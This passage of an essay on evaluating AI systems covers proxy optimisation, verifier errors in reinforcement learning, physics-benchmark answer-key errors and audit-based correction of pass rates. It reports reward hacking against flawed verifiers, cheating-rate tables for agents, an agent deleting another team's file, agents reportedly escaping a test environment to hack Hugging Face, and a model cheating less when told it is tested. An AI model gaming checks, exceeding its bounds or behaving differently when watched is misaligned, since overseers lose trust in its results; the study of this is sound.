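Both results concern the long run and don't show how soon utility starts to fall. Both also assume that resources are, or will become, so scarce that improving one thing means making another worse. While there are spare resources, a system can improve what it measures without harming the rest.

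Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as conditions change, and they prove that a version of this reaches the best state. Neth replies that this requires measuring how much each attribute matters in each state, and that people use proxies because they can't do that. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things get worse, which requires only noticing the decline.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows, for a model of the same kind, that including every attribute in the proxy isn't enough either. In Neth's example, optimizing a proxy that gives happiness a hundred times the weight of beauty leads to the same corner as optimizing one that ignores beauty.

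### Rising reward and falling correctness

Kwa and colleagues mention an early example of such a failure, a 2016 experiment in which a program learned to score highly in a racing game without finishing the course. In 2023, Gao and others trained models against a fixed reward model and found that its reward kept rising while a separate measure of quality peaked and then fell.

Much current training uses a verifier instead, such as a set of software tests, which accepts or rejects each answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this goes wrong. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of all answers that are right is p(1 − q). Suppose that training raises p from 60 to 80 percent, but q also rises, from 20 to 50 percent. Reward has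 gone up by a third, while the share of right answers has fallen from 48 to 40 percent. At any moment, correctness falls if

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

Two effects determine whether q grows. First, training reinforces wrong answers that pass in proportion to how common they already are, so their share tends to grow faster when it is larger. Second, changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones may also make wrong answers that pass more or less likely. In simple simulations, correctness rose along with reward when q started at 10 percent, rose and then fell when it started at 30 percent, and fell throughout when it started at 50 percent.

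Moya and colleagues also prove that, in general, the problem can't be detected from the training record, which contains every prompt, answer, verdict and change to the model. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B. Training proceeds identically and leaves the same record whether both are right, only A is right or only B is right. A program given only this record can't distinguish the three cases, just as a measurement can't detect a change in its null space. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without reducing right answers, because an answer that is wrong in one case is right in another.

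This result concerns what we can establish from the verifier's feedback alone. A mathematician who reads the accepted answers may well see which are wrong, but only by using information the verifier didn't supply.

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only part of the result, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were right. The researchers designed the task to make the failure easy, so these numbers don't indicate how often it happens elsewhere.

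They then repeated the training with audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really right. The correction pushes the model away from the errors that audits find, but only in directions that don't slow the rise in acceptance, so any fall in accepted errors must come with an equal rise in right answers. Correctness reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them. The method's guarantee requires audits that cover all the errors the model makes, though the method worked in the experiment with fewer audits.

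### Comparing the score with the truth at every step

Outside such small tasks, researchers usually can't see the true reward during training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where they can. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a model must explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Only 124,416 combinations of feature values are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered and score the explanation.

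The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against flawed verifiers and recorded the exact score of every answer. Before training, they measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. The model's exact score on new rules was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| What the verifier rewards | Prefers the worse explanation | Exact score after training |
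|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The exact score, with similar features merged | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| The exact score, with 5% noise | 4% | 0.821 |
| Citing the relevant features | 13% | 0.692 |
| The exact score, with 15% noise | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| The exact score, with 30% noise | 31% | 0.641 |
| Stating the right decision | 50% | 0.714 |

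Two of the verifiers don't penalise irrelevant features, and the models trained against them learned to cite too many. In the first run with the verifier that checks for enough features, its score ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. Random noise did similar damage, but a developer would have noticed because the noisy verifier's score fell even further than the exact score. The verifier that checks only the decision soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

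A flawed verifier can also be harmless. One verifier used an outdated set of rules and gave scores that were far too low, but it still ranked explanations well, and the model improved to 0.875 and 0.840. A language model used as a judge ranked the worse explanation higher 9 percent of the time. Training against it reached 0.865, as good as training on the exact score, though this result comes from a single run.

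Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. Rewarding explanations for citing enough features again did worse than exact training in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, down from about 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the possible causes they tested accounts for the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size, though only for small models and one kind of task.

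In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies and conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger a verifier's error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, and a model still scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent without the reversals. Right answers still earned a reward more often than wrong ones, so training mostly reinforced right answers. In another study, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word, and the model's success rate fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When that kind of error occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

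The false-acceptance rate also depends on what produces the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. They also cite an automated search for wrong code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5 percent with repeated attempts.

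### How often current models cheat

Developers use the term "reward hacking" for a model satisfying the check without doing the task properly. This now also happens outside small experiments. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

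In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the task implies. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

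| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google's three models alone range from 8 to 63 percent. Training capable models on imperfect checks therefore doesn't inevitably make them cheat. These rates apply to the scenarios tested and don't show how likely an answer is to be wrong when it passes a check in ordinary use.

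Measuring how often agents cheat requires another imperfect check. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' actions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the language model can miss cases.

A model may also behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work on one environment. On peralice's full benchmark, which is still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, although the two have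 the same rate in Gray Swan's tests.

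## Measuring how far a check can be trusted when no error bound exists

The comparison between residuals and AI evaluation amounts to an argument with three premises:

- A passed check resembles a small residual, because people can compute both without knowing the right answer, and a wrong answer can produce either.
- A small residual limits the error only when a stability result connects the two.
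- Most checks on AI systems have no such result.

It follows that a pass alone certifies little.

Checking a residual is similar to testing a program, but a residual is more informative. In a linear system, the residual equals the matrix times the error, so every error produces a nonzero residual unless the matrix maps it to zero. No such formula relates the mistakes in a program to the tests it fails. A passed test also gives less detail than a residual, because barely acceptable and excellent answers both pass.

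Guaranteeing a small error from a small residual requires a stability result, almost by definition, but a passed check can be evidence without one. If a check passes every right answer and one in five wrong answers, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by five. That may be enough for many purposes, but only if someone has measured how often the check passes wrong answers.

Some AI checks have the equivalent of a stability result. If a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, a proof that Lean accepts establishes it, and anyone can confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by substitution. In both cases, a precise definition determines what counts as correct. Nobody has such a definition for good advice or maintainable code. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass tests, but this is a measurement, and the rate could differ for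 other models or projects.

No constant can be carried over from numerical analysis to behaviour, because behaviour has no agreed norm and no operator. An engineer can write down the rule F that a temperature must satisfy, but nobody can write down F for good advice, so its stability constant is undefined as well as unknown. Part of the argument, however, needs neither a norm nor an operator. If a check passes two answers and only one is right, we cannot tell from the verdict which one it is, just as we cannot tell from a training record which accepted answers are wrong. To measure how often this happens, we only have to decide what counts as right, for example that a code change is right if a maintainer would merge it. That decision partly takes the place of a norm, and different decisions can rank the same AI systems differently.

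Doctors use tests with known error rates, and an AI check with a known error rate could be just as useful, even without a worst-case bound. I think this is true when the cases keep coming from the same source and an occasional mistake is acceptable. A known error rate is not enough when a single rare mistake would be a disaster, or when developers use the check to select or train the answers.

### Condition estimators and manufactured solutions

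Numerical software often works without a proven constant. A condition estimator solves the system for a few chosen right-hand sides instead of computing the inverse matrix, and looks for the largest ratio of the solution's size to the right-hand side's size.

In the nearly parallel system with left sides x + y and x + 1.0001y, the right-hand sides (1, 1) give the answer (1, 0), which in the sum norm suggests a constant of 1/2. The right-hand sides (1, 0) give (10,001, −10,000), which yields the true value, 20,001. An estimator that tried only (1, 1) would therefore greatly underestimate the constant. Hager's method also starts with equal right-hand sides, but it uses each answer to choose the next trial, and here it reaches 20,001 on the second one. The NAG library routine *F07AGF (DGECON)* uses Higham's version of this method.

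Every trial shows a magnification that really occurs, so apart from rounding, the estimate can be too low, and therefore too reassuring, but never too high. NAG describes the estimate as usually close but warns of constructed examples where it is far off. As Rump puts it, "all condition estimators come with a set of counterexamples." O'Leary (1980), in *Estimating Matrix Condition Numbers*, found that the best estimator depends strongly on the norm and that no simple one is consistently best.

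Engineers use these estimators anyway. The textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms* quotes the guide to LAPACK, a standard library for linear algebra, which reports from years of experience that underestimates are very rare. That experience is good evidence because the matrices engineers meet were not chosen to make the estimator fail. Training an AI system on a check, however, can push its answers towards the cases the check gets wrong.

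Another technique is to test the solver on a manufactured solution, where the tester picks the answer first and then works out the problem that has it. For the rod equation −u″ = f, the tester might pick u = sin(πx) and differentiate twice to get f = π² sin(πx). The solver receives only f and the end temperatures, and the tester can then measure its true error at every point. If halving the grid spacing should quarter the error but only halves it, the program probably contains a mistake.

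The choice of answer determines which mistakes the test can find. Since sin(πx) is zero at both ends, a solver that ignores the end temperatures and always uses zero would pass. The answer 1 + x + sin(πx) has the same source f but end temperatures of 1 and 2, so it exposes that mistake. A solver that passes many such tests may still be inaccurate on an engineer's actual problem, which could be much closer to singular.

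### Known answers and faulty answer keys

AI evaluators use known answers in a similar way. They can give a system tasks that somebody has already solved, or plant errors in correct work and count how many a check catches, as Mohammad and Sheikh did with formal statements. Both methods measure true error, but only on the tasks and mistakes the evaluators thought of.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, collected from experts. Many contributors took a calculation from a recent paper and changed its parameters. One problem adapts a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes to four dimensions. Contributors can get the new answer by modifying existing code, but nobody can look it up or guess it. The answers are numerical so that a program can grade them.

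GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search, got 49 of the 50 right. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the expert contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' own solutions. After the contributors corrected them, Astra's answer was right in each of those cases, so it had lost more points to errors in the answer key than to its own mistakes.

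The problem that Astra missed, and that no other agent solved, gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. Its setter started with the equation, and so had information the agents lacked. Chandra and colleagues add that the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question. As with the inverse problems earlier, a known answer does not guarantee that the question determines it. Two other questions left conventions unspecified, and the researchers changed the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had used.

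Each agent also attempted the set only once. Even if the 50 problems were a random sample from a larger collection, a score of 49 would be compatible with a true success rate between about 89 and almost 100 percent.

A larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem in older tests. Physicists reviewed answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they blamed the question, the reference answer or the grading program in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in only four. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same value.

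After the review, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one of the other benchmarks, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. The two scores cover different questions, because the reviewers removed 86 of the 202. On this benchmark and the three public ones, they reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. This efficiently finds correct answers that were marked wrong, but it cannot find wrong answers that the test accepted. It also leaves in faulty questions that the model happened to pass, so the corrected scores could be too high.

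### Correcting a pass rate with a random audit

A random audit can find both kinds of mistake. Evaluators run a cheap check on every answer, have experts judge a small random sample, and use the sample to correct the overall pass rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method. For an average, the estimate is

average check score on all cases + average of (truth − check score) on the audited cases.

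Survey statisticians have long called this formula the difference estimator. It requires no assumption about how the check works or how accurate it is.

Suppose that a check passes 70 percent of an AI system's answers, and that experts audit 200 answers chosen at random, with this result:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Failed | 2 | 58 | 60 |

Count a right answer or a pass as 1, and a wrong answer or a fail as 0. The difference between truth and check is then −1 for the 50 wrong answers that passed, +1 for the two right answers that failed, and 0 for the rest. The mean difference is −48/200 = −0.24, and the standard deviation is 0.45. The corrected estimate is 70 − 24 = 46 percent, with a 95 percent margin of

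1.96 × 0.45/√200 = 0.062,

or about 6 points. If the 70 percent comes from 10,000 answers, its own uncertainty raises the margin only from 6.2 to 6.3 points.

The raw pass rate can be too low as well as too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the system accuracy at which a check's two kinds of mistake cancel out. This check passes 46 percent of wrong answers and fails 2 percent of right ones, so its pass rate overstates the accuracy of any system that is right less than about 96 percent of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones.

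In this example, the check adds little. The 200 audits alone would also give 46 percent, with a margin of 6.9 points. A refinement called PPI++ weights the check's scores according to how well they track the truth. Here the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the margin to 5.7 points. Arawjo (2026) recommends a formula for planning such studies in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. By that formula, the result is as precise as about 290 audits without the check. The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between check and truth, which is 0.31 here. Arawjo advises aiming for at least 0.4 and not using a judge if the figure is below 0.2.

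The more accurate a model's predictions are, the fewer human labels are needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated the share of galaxies with spiral arms from a model's predictions and a sample of human labels. To show that the share exceeds 20 percent, they needed 189 labels with the predictions and 449 without. They also estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. Treating a model's predictions as the truth gave a narrow interval that did not contain the actual figure, while the corrected interval did.

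The margin of 6 points applies to the average, so it does not bound the error in an individual answer as a stability constant would. In the example, 50 of the 140 audited answers that passed were wrong, so the next answer that passes has about a 36 percent chance of being wrong. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 7,800 audits.

A small audit can miss rare mistakes. If 30 audited cases show no disagreement, the standard deviation is zero and the formula attaches no uncertainty to the correction, even though the check could still be wrong in almost 10 percent of cases. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the audited sample, with one mistake in each direction, and disclosing them. Arawjo also recommends auditing at least 30 cases for each condition being compared and refuses to report corrected results with fewer than 15.

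### When the audit does not match the cases

The most important assumption is that the audited cases come from the same distribution as the rest. If the experts in the example had audited only answers that passed, the mean difference would have been −50/140, or −0.36, and the estimate 34 percent. If they had audited only answers that failed, the estimate would have been 73 percent. Neither is close to 46 percent, and more audits of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. Reviewers often choose cases selectively, and *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) treats this as normal.

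A known mismatch is easier to correct. If the experts had audited passes and failures separately, they could have weighted the two results by 70 and 30 percent and recovered −0.24. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a general version of this correction for samples that differ from the target in a known way. But weighting can't correct for a kind of case that never appears in the audit.

The method also assumes that nobody adjusted the check using the audited cases. Arawjo warns that even rewording a judge's instructions after looking at disagreements spoils the audit, because the judge then looks better on those cases than on the others. The audits must also be correct. If the reference answers wrongly reject 4 percent of all answers, the estimate will be 4 points too low however many cases the experts audit.

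In Arawjo's simulations, skipping the correction was often most dangerous when the judge agreed closely with people, which is when evaluators may be tempted to skip it. For ratings on a scale, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. A likely reason is that a judge can give one system's answers a small, steady bonus and still agree with people on most answers. The less random noise the judge's scores contain, the more likely this bonus is to produce a statistically significant difference between systems that are equally good.

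Another shortcut is to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for other models. If the judge passes a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

share of right answers = (pass rate − f)/(s − f).

For the example, this gives (0.70 − 0.46)/(0.98 − 0.46), again 46 percent. The denominator s − f is called Youden's J. If s and f are fixed, an error of 1 point in the pass rate becomes an error of 1/J points in the estimate, so 1/J acts as a stability constant for the average. It is 1.9 here, and it grows without limit as the judge gets closer to guessing. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the estimate based on differences is more precise than this one in large samples, but the audit for the formula with s and f can seemingly be reused.

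Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested such reuse on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one set of error rates to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error that firmly excluded a tie.

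The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma, so 1/J was about 11 for Gemma. When each model had its own audit, PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, which was the right direction but still too much. On mathematics questions, where Fiedler found no clear difference in J and the models were almost exactly tied, using shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. An audit of one model can therefore mislead about another even without an obvious warning.

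### When a second check adds information

A random audit can also measure how many of the first check's mistakes a second check would catch. In the example, the first check caught 58 of the 108 wrong answers and passed 50. Suppose one candidate for a second check catches 63 of the 108, including all 58 that the first check caught, and another catches only 40, all of them among the 50 that passed. If neither rejects any right answers, adding the more accurate candidate reduces the share of wrong answers among accepted answers from 36 to 33 percent, while adding the less accurate one reduces it to 10 percent.

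Agreement between checks is weak evidence if the same fault can affect both. Rump gives a system of three equations for which every Matlab release from 2008 through 2017 returned a computed residual of exactly zero. The 2012 and 2017 answers differ only in two binary digits of one of the three numbers, yet both are only about half the size of the true solution, so their agreement was almost no evidence that either was correct. The 2017 releases did warn that the matrix might be ill-conditioned, which is different information from the residual.

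Two AI judges may likewise have learned the same mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' study of formal statements, the second judge almost never rejected what the first had accepted, although the models came from different companies. Judges from the same company may have even more in common. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses a single family of models for all its agents and judges, and a model also supplied the reference labels for 39 of its 54 code-quality cases. It therefore cannot separate the faults of AI judges in general from those of this family, and it names replication with other families as the most valuable next step.

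The experts' mistakes in the physics problems came to light because Astra derived the answers separately and got different numbers. When two derivations agree to several digits, coincidence is unlikely, but they could still share an error. Many of the problems adapt a published paper, so an expert and an agent could both copy the same misprinted formula. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their own problems. A review that starts from disagreements would miss any mistake that the expert and the agent shared.
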